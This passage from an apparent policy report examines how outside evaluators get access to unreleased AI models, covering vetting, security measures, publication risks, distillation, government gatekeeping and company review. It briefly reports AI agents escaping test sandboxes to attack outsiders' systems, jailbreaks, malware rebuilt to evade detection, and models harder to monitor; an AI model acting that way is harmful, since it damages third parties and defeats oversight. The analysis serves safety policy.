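2. The researchers must show that they belong to a research organization, are independent of commercial interests and can keep the data secure. They must also disclose who funds the work and explain why they need the data to study the platform's risks to society or its efforts to reduce them. Finally, they must commit to publishing their results free of charge.
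3. The regulator in the platform's home country makes the final decision. It grants the status only for the project in the application.
4. That regulator orders the platform to provide the data. The platform has 15 days to ask for changes, either because it doesn't have the data or because sharing it would seriously endanger security or confidential information. It must suggest an alternative, and the regulator has 15 days to decide.
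5. The regulator can end the access if it investigates and finds that the researchers no longer meet the conditions. It must hear from them first.

Tying the status to one project makes it harder for a real researcher to use the access for something else. If the university group received a model to study hacking and then used it to build a commercial product, the regulator could compare that use with the group's written application. The regulator would still need some way to learn how the group had used the model, such as records of its use.

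The conditions on security are designed for data, which mainly need protection from theft and leaks. They don't cover what happens if the system under study attacks other people's computers, so an AI version would need a separate condition on containment.

The requirement of independence from commercial interests would also be a problem, because many of the most experienced AI evaluators are companies. It is meant to keep out people who want a platform's data for business, but Irregular would probably fail it too, and Apollo Research might. A law could instead require evaluators to disclose their clients and bar them from testing any model in which they have a financial stake.

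### What identity checks can do

The identity checks in Anthropic's and OpenAI's programs for security workers make a ban easier to enforce, because a banned user needs another identity to regain access. Without such checks, a suspended user can open a new account, as Reid Southen did with Midjourney.

Identity checks are much less useful for predicting what verified people will do. The contractor's employee in the Mythos leak would presumably have passed one. Anthropic's rule on replacing access keys would cut off an outsider with an old key, but an employee who shares keys deliberately can share the new one too. Anthropic's higher tiers also require company-controlled devices, which protect better because they make it harder to use a login elsewhere.

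### RUSI's proposals for secure access

Hurel and colleagues wrote their proposals for the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defense think tank, with funding from Google. They drew on three workshops in late 2025 and consulted 39 experts, including evaluators, security specialists and staff of AI companies. They adopted the three access levels that Charnock and colleagues had proposed and added a method for matching security measures to each level.

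First, an evaluator and a developer identify what the evaluator needs access to, such as the model's answers, its internals or its training data. A matrix then rates the risks of each kind of access as low, medium or high. For example, permission to read a model's internals carries a high risk of theft. Permission to change them carries the highest risk overall, because someone could remove safety controls or plant a backdoor. Access to answers is among the least risky, though it can still help someone find jailbreaks or copy the model.

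The two sides then choose measures for the relevant risks:

- *Technical measures* include hardware security keys, logins that expire automatically, and protected computing environments that don't let anyone export the weights. The developer is responsible for these.
- *Procedural measures* include screening staff, recording sessions, and checking regularly who still has access. The developer and evaluator share responsibility for most of them.
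- *Contractual measures* include a security assessment before access begins, a duty to report breaches, and a deadline for telling the developer about dangerous abilities. Contracts can also protect good-faith researchers from liability.

RUSI wants developers and evaluators to turn these measures into common standards and to update the matrix as they learn from incidents. The current ratings are the experts' judgments, which Hurel and colleagues call indicative.

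The July incidents exposed a gap in the proposals, which RUSI had published in May. Hurel and colleagues mention that a model might misbehave on its own, but they concentrate on risks that people cause or enable. Their matrix links only two of its eight risks to a model's tools and network connections, yet the agents reached their victims through those connections. The accidents did not depend on evaluators having access to a model's internals.

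### Which checks would have worked

The table applies each approach to the earlier cases, on the assumption that it had been in force at the time.

| Case | Identity checks | Vetting like Article 40's | RUSI's measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Espionage campaign, 2025 | Might have helped if Anthropic had required them for all security work | No, since the operators didn't need research status | No, since they apply to approved evaluators |
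| LLaMA leak, 2023 | No, since Meta had already approved the researchers | Possibly, through the conditions on data security | Probably, if the weights had stayed in a protected environment |
| Mythos leak, 2026 | No, since the login was genuine | Unlikely | Probably, through narrower permissions and monitoring |
| OpenAI and Hugging Face | No | No | Monitoring might have helped, but they don't cover a developer's internal tests |
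| AISI and Mythos 5 | No | No | Monitoring might have helped, but they don't cover government evaluators |
| Anthropic and Irregular | No | Only by excluding Irregular | Possibly, if a security assessment had found the open connection |

Vetting researchers would have done little to prevent the accidents, which caused the clearest harm to outsiders of any case involving evaluators. Containment rules would have done more, and they don't require anyone to judge a researcher's motives. These rules could require a test of the sandbox before each study, live monitoring, and a named person with the authority to stop a run.

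### Researchers who would be shut out

Every condition also excludes some honest people. Article 40's requirement that researchers be affiliated with a research organization would exclude Southen and the hobbyist who finds jailbreaks at home, however careful they were. Anthropic's higher tiers are also open only to organizations. Independent researchers could meet an identity check more easily, but those who publish under a pseudonym would have to reveal their real name to the company they study.

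Eligibility rules could also keep out researchers in poorer countries. Article 40 doesn't explicitly require a research organization to be in the EU, but the research has to concern risks there. A similar AI law might not help a team in Kenya that wanted to study how a model fails in Swahili. RUSI's measures don't exclude anyone by location, but a small laboratory may not be able to afford the staff screening, security training and formal assessments. Shutting out people who speak languages with little training data would make some flaws harder to find.

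Hurel and colleagues recognize this danger and cite a warning that overly strict access policies could "centralise power and stifle critical research." Part of their plan would help by having the developer provide the technical measures. A small team could then work in a protected environment on the developer's servers instead of building its own. A university or nonprofit could also sponsor independent researchers and take responsibility for their conduct, as Longpre and colleagues suggested.

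The university group could probably meet Article 40's conditions, since it belongs to a university and plans to publish. The staff screening in RUSI's measures shouldn't be a problem either if it covers each member's past conduct, but screening by citizenship would put the group's fundamental research exclusion at risk.

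## Whether access and publication spread dangerous capabilities

Even if a developer vets the university group, contains its tests and has good reason to trust its members, the group's work could still give a dangerous ability to people who didn't have it. The group might publish a method that criminals can follow or release a tool they can run. Someone might also steal the model's weights, or copy its skills by collecting its answers.

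The harm from a leak depends on what its recipients could get elsewhere. A criminal who can already download an equally good hacking model gains very little from a leak.

### Who gains from papers, tools, weights and answers

Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, argue that publishing a finding most helps people who are skilled enough to use it but not to discover it themselves. They call this range of skill the "Goldilocks zone." Less skilled people can't use the finding, and more skilled people would have worked it out anyway.

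The zone depends on what researchers release. Shevlane and Dafoe discuss scientific ideas, code and weights, and distillation adds a fourth route.

| Route | Who gains most | What they gain that they couldn't easily get elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Written findings | Skilled rivals, such as another AI laboratory | An idea they hadn't had, or evidence that a method works |
| Tools and datasets | Criminals with modest skills | Working software that they would have needed experts to build |
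| Leaked weights | People who can run a large model but can't afford to train one | All of the model's abilities, with safeguards they can remove, until an open model catches up |
| Distillation | Developers with their own models | Training data that carries over some of the model's skills, at a fraction of the usual cost |

Tools for AI-driven cyberattacks have already spread widely. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reports that the method behind the 2025 Claude espionage campaign has since reached every kind of attacker the company investigated, from state services to lone individuals. Free programs such as PentAGI now reproduce much of the software that lets a model run an attack step by step. Evaluators build similar software to test models, so publishing a good test can help attackers, though it helps them less when they can already download a decent alternative.

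### When publishing helps defenders more than attackers

In 2019 OpenAI held back the full version of GPT-2, an early language model, because people might use it to mass-produce fake news. Many researchers objected with arguments borrowed from computer security. Security researchers who find a software flaw usually warn the vendor first and publish later, reasoning that criminals will find the flaw anyway and defenders need to know about it. Shevlane and Dafoe asked whether the same reasoning works for AI.

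In their account, publication helps attackers more when they would not have found the knowledge themselves, when they can understand it, and when they need little else to use it. It helps defenders more when they didn't already know about the problem, when many people will work on a solution, and when a solution exists and is easy to spread.

Software flaws do well on this test because a vendor can often write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and millions of computers install it automatically. Flaws in physical locks are harder to fix. In 2003 a researcher showed how to work out a building's master key from one ordinary key, and the only complete remedy was to replace the whole lock system.

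Shevlane and Dafoe expected AI to resemble the locks more often than the software, because AI can imitate people and so exploit ordinary social habits. In one case, criminals used artificial speech to impersonate a chief executive by phone. Nobody can patch the habit of trusting a familiar voice, though software that detects fake voices might help. But attackers can train their systems to evade it, and using it widely could mean monitoring everyone's calls.

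They tentatively concluded that publishing would do more security harm than good in a significant fraction of AI cases. They left out other benefits of publication, such as scientific progress and outside scrutiny of laboratories, so a paper could harm security on balance and still deserve to be published.

They also reject the common excuse that someone else will soon publish the same thing. Researchers should ask what they would want the whole field to do. Governments that write publication rules have to think this way anyway, because their rules cover everyone.

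### How well this fits recent cases

The AI danger that worried the Commerce Department in June was hacking. Hacking mostly concerns software, where Shevlane and Dafoe thought disclosure worked best. If the university group's model finds a flaw in a browser, the vendor can patch it and the group can then publish.

But that system depends on people fixing flaws about as fast as others find them. *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) describes "Black October," a rush of critical flaws in widely used software that strained emergency response teams. Attackers also learn from disclosure. Anthropic found criminals who raced to exploit newly patched flaws before users installed the updates, and who appeared to search bug reports for information about their targets. Both problems are reasons to wait until well after the patch to publish attack code, but much weaker reasons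 to hide the flaw's existence.

The harm from publishing a jailbreak depends on the kind of model. When Amazon's researchers got past Fable's safeguards, Anthropic trained a new filter that protected every user at once. Publishing a jailbreak after such a fix does little harm. Nobody can update all the copies of an open model, so publishing a jailbreak for one is more like publishing the master-key method. But people can often strip an open model's safeguards without a jailbreak, so the paper may not help them much.

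Their concern about detection has proved well founded. Anthropic described a Russian espionage group whose AI agents checked whether security products detected its malware and, if one did, rebuilt the malware until it went undetected. Such a group could also test its malware against a freely available detector.

Much safety research, such as measuring how often a model lies to its users, doesn't raise these problems. The case for special publication limits therefore applies only to a fairly small part of the field, mainly working attacks and the tools that produce them.

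### The bird flu papers

Scientists and governments had a similar dispute over H5N1 bird flu. The virus had killed more than half of the several hundred people known to have caught it, but it rarely spread from person to person. In 2011 two teams, led by Ron Fouchier at Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka at the University of Wisconsin, made versions that spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. The U.S. National Institutes of Health had funded both teams. Fouchier submitted a paper to *Science* and Kawaoka one to *Nature*.

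In December 2011 the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which advises the U.S. government, recommended that the journals publish the general conclusions but leave out details that would let someone repeat the work. The government asked the journals to comply but did not order them to. The editors were willing to consider withholding the details if legitimate researchers could still get them.

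Flu researchers agreed in January 2012 to pause such experiments. In February, participants at a World Health Organization meeting, most of them flu experts, favored publishing both papers in full. The U.S. board reversed itself in late March after reading revised manuscripts. It voted unanimously to publish Kawaoka's paper and 12 to 6 to publish Fouchier's.

By then, Fouchier's revised paper had made clearer that the ferrets infected through the air had not died. Board members had also heard more about how the results could help health officials recognize dangerous changes in wild viruses. And officials had found no practical way to share the withheld details with the scientists who needed them, partly because of export controls. *Nature* published its paper in May, and *Science* followed in June.

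The Dutch government had meanwhile decided that Fouchier needed an export license to send the manuscript to *Science*, because the journal was outside the European Union. Fouchier applied under protest and received the license in April 2012. Erasmus then challenged the requirement in court. EU export rules exempted information in the public domain and "basic scientific research," defined as work not primarily directed toward a specific practical aim.

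In September 2013 a court in Haarlem ruled for the government, reading both exemptions narrowly and finding that Fouchier's work had a practical aim. An appeals court in Amsterdam set that ruling aside in July 2015 on procedural grounds, without deciding whether Fouchier had needed the license.

The American exclusion has no such test of purpose. AI safety researchers would do badly under the Haarlem court's approach, because reducing harm is a practical aim. A country that copied the European wording could exempt a theoretical study of how models learn while requiring a license for a study of how to stop them from helping terrorists.

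The episode also shows why it is hard to withhold a finding after others have seen it. Fouchier had described the result at a conference in September 2011, three months before the board's request, and editors and reviewers had already seen the papers. Nobody has publicly linked either paper to an attack. This is reassuring but limited evidence about a danger that was always unlikely and could have killed millions of people.

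### Withheld weaknesses in cryptography

On December 5, 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that, while testing unreleased models, each had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies reported the weaknesses to the U.S. government and consulted it on what to disclose and when. They did not name the affected encryption methods. They restricted access to the findings and are not publishing how they found the weaknesses or exactly when.

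Anthropic and OpenAI urged everyone to switch to the newer U.S. standards for *post-quantum* cryptography, which are designed to resist future quantum computers. These standards rely on different mathematics, and the weaknesses don't affect them. The companies also moved their own deadline for switching up by several years, to the first half of 2027. They see no immediate threat to the public.

Shevlane and Dafoe's account supports this choice fairly well. A remedy exists, but organizations will need months or years to install it, and attackers could use a published method in the meantime. Defenders can also switch to the new standards without knowing how the old ones fail. Flu scientists, by contrast, needed to know the particular mutations to look for them.

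Withholding the methods also means that other cryptographers can't look for related weaknesses or suggest temporary protections, and a company with hundreds of systems can't tell which to replace first. The methods may not stay secret for long. Two companies made these discoveries separately, and they acknowledge in their statement that American laboratories aren't the only ones doing such research. They also cite the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, who argued that slowing legitimate research wouldn't stop adversaries from making similar discoveries.

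If the university group had made this discovery, it could have published everything without warning anyone first. Export regulations would have applied to the method only if the group had withheld it, which creates an incentive to publish. A sensible publication rule for safety research would reverse that incentive by making it easy to report a dangerous finding confidentially and publish the rest.

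### What an open model could already do

The most direct way to judge the extra risk from a leaked model is to compare it with models that anyone can download. In July 2026, the British and American government testing bodies, UK AISI and CAISI, made this comparison for Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, shortly before the planned release of its weights. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) compares the model with the best American closed models on two tests.

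| Test | Kimi K3 | Best American closed models |
|---|---|---|
| Turning 41 known flaws in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine into attacks that run any code the attacker wants | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average |
| Attacking a simulated company network in 32 steps | Step 17 on average; finished in 1 of 10 attempts | Step 28.5 on average; the best two finished in 6 and 7 of 10 attempts |

Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of this. The testers had switched off the American models' safeguards, so the comparison doesn't show what ordinary customers could do with those models, as Woodward and Rogoyski point out. But it is the right comparison for research access, because the university group wants a model with its safeguards off.

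The results suggest that a criminal who stole such a model in July would have gained something substantial, the ability to write complete attacks on well-protected software. The model would also have made attacks on small, poorly defended companies more reliable, but the ability to carry them out would not have been entirely new. The simulated network was also an easy target, because it had no active defenders and the testers had planted a way through it.

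The gap between open and closed models changes quickly. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that open models lagged in hacking ability by 6 to 10 months through most of 2025 and by 4 to 7 months by July 2026. AISI calls the lag a short window in which defenders can prepare. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reports that a later open model, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, was 6 to 7 months behind on a hacking index from the research group Epoch AI.

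The lag is shorter for general ability. Epoch AI puts the average since January 2026 at four months. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) estimated on December 3 that the newer Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind. A model can be close to the leaders in general ability but well behind them at hacking, so a developer should use the figure for the ability it is worried about.

Lambert, who writes a newsletter about AI, argued earlier in the autumn that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Anthropic had accidentally released the weights of Mythos in April. Lambert judged that GLM-5.3 had since reached the same level, and little seemed to have changed more than a month after its release. On this view, a leak would have brought forward risks that were coming anyway. After Black October, at the end of the month, Lambert still largely stood by the argument but was nervous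 about it and no longer sure that "fine" was the right word.

Lambert reasons partly that an attacker needs more than a model. Epoch AI used GLM-5.3 to build a website that could steal files from anyone who visited it in Firefox, but a criminal would still have to get people to visit the site. The harm from a leak is therefore smaller than one would expect from the model's test scores, though not negligible.

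Closed models are also improving. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a simulated network with stronger security and no way in deliberately left for attackers. The two OpenAI models, with their safeguards off, broke through its defences in every run they completed, while OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never did. A leak of one of the newer models would therefore give criminals a new advantage even after open models had caught up with Mythos. An unreleased model, like the one the university group wants, could be even further ahead.

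### The trial with 153 novices

In biology, a model's test scores may be a weaker guide to what its users can do. For *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to learn the main steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless stand-in for a dangerous virus. The researchers randomly assigned 77 participants to use leading AI models as well as the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. Participants had a full laboratory but no instructors.

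Four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) completed the three core tasks, a difference far from statistically significant. More of the AI group succeeded at growing cells (68.8% against 55.3%), but this difference narrowly missed the usual standard for significance. AI users got further in 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. But the models' suggestions for genetic sequences and materials were often wrong, and both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource.

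Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues also pooled the results of all the tasks. They estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. A value below 1 would mean that AI reduced the chance of success. The trial is good evidence against a very large effect, but it can't rule out a moderate one.

The developers' safety classifiers were off during the trial, as they might be for a safety evaluator. So if a researcher had shared a login with a novice in mid-2025, the novice would probably not have gotten much closer to making a virus. But developers have released much stronger models since then. The trial's participants were also probably below Shevlane and Dafoe's Goldilocks zone. A biologist who can handle cells but isn't an expert in viruses might gain considerably more, and the trial wasn't designed to measure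 that.

### Distillation through false accounts

Rivals have allegedly distilled Claude on a large scale. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic told U.S. senators in June that Alibaba's Qwen laboratory had used another 25,000 fraudulent accounts for nearly 29 million exchanges. By September, the number of exchanges for Alibaba was 151 million, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese military researchers and tech giants caught using Claude*.

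These counts are Anthropic's allegations, and Anthropic competes with the firms it accuses. The Special Competitive Studies Project, an American think tank that studies technological competition with China, makes this point in *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*. It adds that Chinese engineers have made real advances themselves, so distillation isn't necessarily the cause of a narrowing gap.

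The U.S. government has made similar accusations. A September 2026 advisory from the NSA, CISA and FBI names six companies and says Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Fable had been on public sale for less than three weeks in total when Moonshot released Kimi K3. If the agencies are right, a rival can collect useful data very quickly.

None of these reports describes a rival using research access. The companies allegedly used false accounts, shared subscriptions and *transfer stations*, which are go-between services that hide where a request comes from. Taking access away from safety researchers would not have stopped the companies.

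Research access could still give a distiller training data that the safeguarded model doesn't provide. The Decoder, a technology news site, suggested that distillation may explain why Kimi K3 was so far behind American models at writing attacks. One possible reason is that Fable's safeguards pass some hacking requests to a weaker model, so anyone who copied Fable's answers would have collected few of its best attacks. A model without safeguards would give much better training data, so developers that offer one to evaluators should limit and log requests.

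A limit on each account wouldn't be enough for the public version. Alibaba's alleged campaign averaged fewer than 1,200 exchanges per account, and an evaluator could easily send more than that in one automated test. The agencies advise developers to watch for new accounts that immediately use as much as they can, which also describes many evaluators. They also recommend subtly altering the answers given to suspected distillers. If a developer mistook the university group for a distiller, the group might unknowingly publish false results. This is a practical argument for some kind of recognized research status, since a developer that knows who its evaluators are can give them unaltered answers.

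### A break-even example

The following numbers are invented, but they show how a developer could weigh these risks. Suppose it is deciding whether to give the university group an unreleased model without safeguards, and it estimates that:

- there is a 5% chance that the group will find a serious fault that everyone else would have missed
- finding the fault would avoid $200 million of harm
- there is a 1% chance that the access will lead to a leak of the model
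- a leak would add $100 million of harm for each month until an open model has the same abilities

The expected benefit is 5% of $200 million, or $10 million. The expected cost is 1% of $100 million, or $1 million, for each month that open models are behind. The two are equal when open models are ten months behind. If the lag is shorter, the developer should grant access.

That calculation assumes that the fault would do the same harm however capable open models are. This is reasonable if, for example, the fault is that the model deceives its users. But suppose the fault is a hole in the safeguards that stop the model from helping hackers. Criminals no longer need the hole once they can download an equally capable open model, so finding it avoids less harm. If finding it avoids $10 million of harm for each month that open models are behind, and they are 20 months behind, the total is still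 $200 million.

| How far open models are behind | Expected cost of a leak | Expected benefit if the fault is deception | Expected benefit if the fault is a hole in the hacking safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 months | $20 million | $10 million | $10 million |
| 6 months | $6 million | $10 million | $3 million |
| 3 months | $3 million | $10 million | $1.5 million |

With open models six months behind, access is worthwhile for finding deception but not for finding the hole in the safeguards. A shorter lag doesn't help in the second case, because it reduces the harm and the benefit equally. For the expected benefit to equal the expected harm, the developer would have to cut the chance of a leak to 0.5%. It might achieve that by keeping the weights on its own servers, since someone who stole the group's login could use the model only until the developer closed the account.

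The example leaves out accidents during tests, which would add to the harm. It also assumes that harm builds up steadily. If the leaked model could help someone start a pandemic, a single month might be enough for a catastrophe, and the developer would need a far lower chance of a leak.

The same calculation applies to publication, except that the information is certain to spread. Publishing is then worthwhile only if the finding adds little harm or the harm ends soon. For example, a measurement of how often a model lies adds little harm, and attack code does only short-lived harm once most users have installed the patch.

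## Who grants access, and what researchers give up for it

In that example, the developer makes the estimates and decides alone, and the university group can't check the estimates or appeal the decision. The EU's code of practice commits the companies that sign it to admit some outside evaluators, though the companies mostly choose them. Elsewhere, outsiders usually test unreleased models at the discretion of the developer and, increasingly, of the U.S. government.

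### The UK institute's autumn

The UK AI Security Institute is better placed than almost any other outside evaluator. When Anthropic announced Mythos in April 2026, the institute was the only government body outside the United States to receive it for safety testing, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). The institute published its findings six days later. But it has no legal power to make a company share a model (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, 2026). It relies on developers' goodwill, and Parliament would have to pass a law to change that.

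Around the start of September, Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without submitting it to the UK AI Security Institute. Jones (2026), in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute*, reports that this was the first time the company had bypassed the institute. Anthropic said that only "a set of US organisations" could use the model for now, and that it was working with the U.S. government to add partners in the US and abroad. That same week, the institute tested OpenAI's Astra, whose hacking ability OpenAI rates as "critical". Doubts about the institute's ability to handle a dangerous model therefore don't easily explain why it didn't receive Mythos 5.1.

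On September 22, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Two days later, Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies to keep these models from the institute until U.S. agencies had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026). A senior U.S. official told Politico that the developers were American companies and that "this has been our policy with every new frontier model."

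Testing at home first is reasonable if an agency that protects American networks wants to know what a model can do to them before anyone abroad finds out. But the official named no risk that British testers posed, and the Astra test fits the stated policy only if U.S. agencies had already finished testing that model. Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026) had offered a less flattering explanation in July, describing advanced models as a new tool of American influence over allies.

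On October 11, The Telegraph reported that the administration had restored the institute's access to unreleased models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Butcher (2026) writes in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* that Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, had lobbied privately before access was restored. Cavanaugh and Camilleri put the interruption at 17 days, the time between the two newspaper reports. Counting from Mythos 5.1, it lasted more than a month. Butcher includes that model, writing that a White House order led Anthropic to restrict it, but the Anthropic statement that Jones quotes mentions no order.

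The AI Security Institute has since published *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2, 2026), which draws on tests of models before release and warns that several of the properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening. Without the institute's early access, the public would have had to wait for developers to report this about their own products.

Outsiders cannot easily tell how secure the restored access is. A member of Parliament asked in January which developers had given the institute their latest models before release. Narayan (2026) answered in *Artificial Intelligence* that the government "does not give a running commentary on models being tested."

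The institute's directors wrote to Prime Minister Andy Burnham on November 29 (de Zoete and Burnikell (2026), *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*). The next day, Burnham read two passages to a parliamentary committee. Both concern how fast AI is advancing and whether people can keep control of it, not access to models. Burnham then set out four principles for international talks. One was that independent experts, "potentially embedded within the AI labs," should be able to check how developers manage risks (transcript in Byrne (2026), *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham*). If it became law, this would be better than relying on developers' goodwill, but Burnham presented the principles as the start of a conversation and did not say who would choose the experts.

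### The White House and the partner lists

By then the administration had begun to influence which American organizations could use new models. In late June it asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6 to partners the government approved. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) quotes a memo in which Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told employees that this was "not our preferred long term model" for releases.

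In July, CNBC reported, citing two people familiar with the matter, that the administration was deciding which companies and other bodies got new models from Anthropic and OpenAI (Constantin, 2026, *The White House is now deciding who gets access*). Anthropic already ran a program for selected partners called Project Glasswing, and OpenAI ran one called Daybreak. According to Quartz (2026), a new government program called Gold Eagle would require a central body to approve each partner before a company could include it in a launch.

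The White House said participation was voluntary. In Benzinga's *Trump Administration Seeks Control*, an official insisted that "decisions on timing and scope of releases rest entirely with the companies" and pointed to an executive order signed in June. The order told agencies to develop a classified method for measuring models' hacking abilities. Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026) reports that two presidential advisers had pushed for wording that would rule out mandatory licensing.

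Both accounts may be accurate. A company can be legally free to ignore the government's advice and still follow it, especially if the Commerce Department has just forced a competitor to withdraw two models and could do so again. It is unclear from the reports how often officials have rejected a partner, or whether any of those partners was a research group. But an evaluator that needs access to a model before release would presumably need the same approval.

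Citing national security, the administration also told the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June to stop publishing reports on its evaluations of advanced models, according to *White House Restricts Public AI Safety Reports Amid Security Concerns* (Mahasenan, 2026). The restriction either had exceptions or didn't last, since the center and the UK institute published their comparison of Kimi K3 with American models in July.

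Even basic facts about government testing aren't always public. The Commerce Department announced in May that Google, xAI and Microsoft had agreed to submit their models for security tests, but the details later disappeared from its website, according to Reuters reporters Rozen, Acharya and Shakil. In August the White House announced a framework for evaluating advanced models but did not release it to the public (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #79*). Without access to the framework, evaluators will have difficulty preparing to meet its criteria.

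### A few days to test

Evaluators who do get in often have very little time. The blogger miclchen, in *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, collected the testing periods that developers and evaluators have disclosed. These are some of the clearest:

| Model and release date | Evaluator | Time for testing |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | METR | 7 days |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | METR | 3 weeks |
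| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, November 2025 | METR | 2 weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | UK AI Security Institute | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | UK AI Security Institute | 3 working days |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | SecureBio, which tests for biological risks | 8 days |

All of these periods are shorter than the 20 business days that the EU code treats as suitable for most evaluations. The GPT-5 evaluation came closest, at three weeks, although METR received a first version four weeks (about 20 business days) before release. The 17-day interruption in Britain was longer than every period in the table except the one for GPT-5, so a delay that is short by diplomatic standards can use up all the time an evaluator has to test a model before release.

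The list was compiled with the help of an AI model, and its author checked only some of the entries. Many developers have never said how long their testers had, and companies that gave testers more time may be among them.

Short access can also leave an evaluator with nothing to publish. Apollo Research received one version of Claude Opus 4.6 on January 24, 2026, and another two days later, with the launch due on February 5. Apollo thought the experiments it needed would take significant time to develop, so it decided not to give a formal assessment. That was probably better than rushing out a reassuring result, but it left the public with one fewer outside opinion on the model, and Anthropic did not have to delay the launch to get that opinion.

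### Confidential evidence and company review

Evaluators also accept limits on what they can say. METR's 2026 work for Anthropic shows what they get in return and how much the terms can vary.

In August, Anthropic published a report on the risks from its models and gave METR a fuller internal version. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed with the company that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models was low, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment." Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version made them think its monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

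This is a strong argument for confidential access, because someone who read only the public report would have overestimated how good the monitoring was. The drawback is that readers can't examine those examples and have to trust METR's judgment of them.

Anthropic had the right to veto the review or remove any part of it. It removed nothing, and Jurkovic and colleagues write that they made only minor changes in response to its comments and kept all their conclusions. So Anthropic let METR publish sharp criticism in this case. Readers still can't know whether a reviewer who expects to need the company's permission again would soften the criticism from the first draft.

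The terms had improved by November. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) covers a different part of the same report, and METR had much more internal data for it. Anthropic could now remove only non-public information. METR could tell readers that Anthropic had done so, and whether METR's findings depended heavily on the missing material. METR again agreed that the risk of catastrophe had been low, but it thought the models might already have crossed an early-warning threshold that Anthropic had set.

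Even if evaluators can disclose that a review was redacted, readers still can't see the missing evidence. At the November 30 hearing, Liam Byrne, the member of Parliament who published the transcript, complained that Anthropic had redacted much of an evaluator's published evidence, apparently meaning this review. METR has another useful practice for showing a company's influence. When METR (2026) revised its review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, it published both the original and the updated version, with an appendix on the differences.

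Preparing for an outside review can itself turn up problems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company's July search of its test records missed a fourth break-in, which staff found in August while gathering transcripts to share with METR. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no further cases as serious.

### The OpenAI dismissals

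An evaluator inside a company depends on employees to explain the records, and those employees also have confidentiality duties. By October 1, 2026, OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Bot Mutiny's *Fired OpenAI Safety Researchers Deny Wrongdoing* (2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI suspected them of sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organization.

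OpenAI said an investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information." It called this a breach of trust and denied that the dismissals were related to safety concerns or speaking out. Chan (2026), in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, notes that the company gave no more specific reason.

The researchers dispute this. Korbak reported being told that the problem was how Korbak had communicated with METR, which OpenAI had brought in to investigate the break-in at Hugging Face. Korbak said "talking to METR" was part of the job. Balesni worked with other companies on making sure AI systems can still be monitored, and the three researchers wrote in an open letter that Balesni had removed sensitive details from materials before sharing them. Balesni believes OpenAI fired them for putting safety ahead of the company's near-term interests.

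Outsiders can't tell who is right because OpenAI hasn't said what information it means. A company may have good reason to punish a careless disclosure, even to an evaluator it invited. METR also published a detailed report on the Hugging Face incident in late August, so the dispute did not stop that investigation.

OpenAI's dismissal of the three researchers could weaken the next evaluation. The researchers wrote that former colleagues were now "afraid to speak and operate" as they had before. The researchers have an interest in saying so, but employees who don't know why OpenAI dismissed their colleagues can't be sure which conversations are safe. Companies could reduce this problem with a written list of what staff may tell an evaluator, agreed before the work begins.

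### When access costs the freedom to publish

American evaluators who give up the freedom to publish in exchange for access may also lose the legal protection of the fundamental research exclusion, which covers results only if researchers are free to publish them.

Suppose the developer offers the university group its unreleased model and sends a contract. These are some clauses it might contain, with their likely effects on the group's own results:

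| What the clause lets the company do | Effect on the exclusion |
|---|---|
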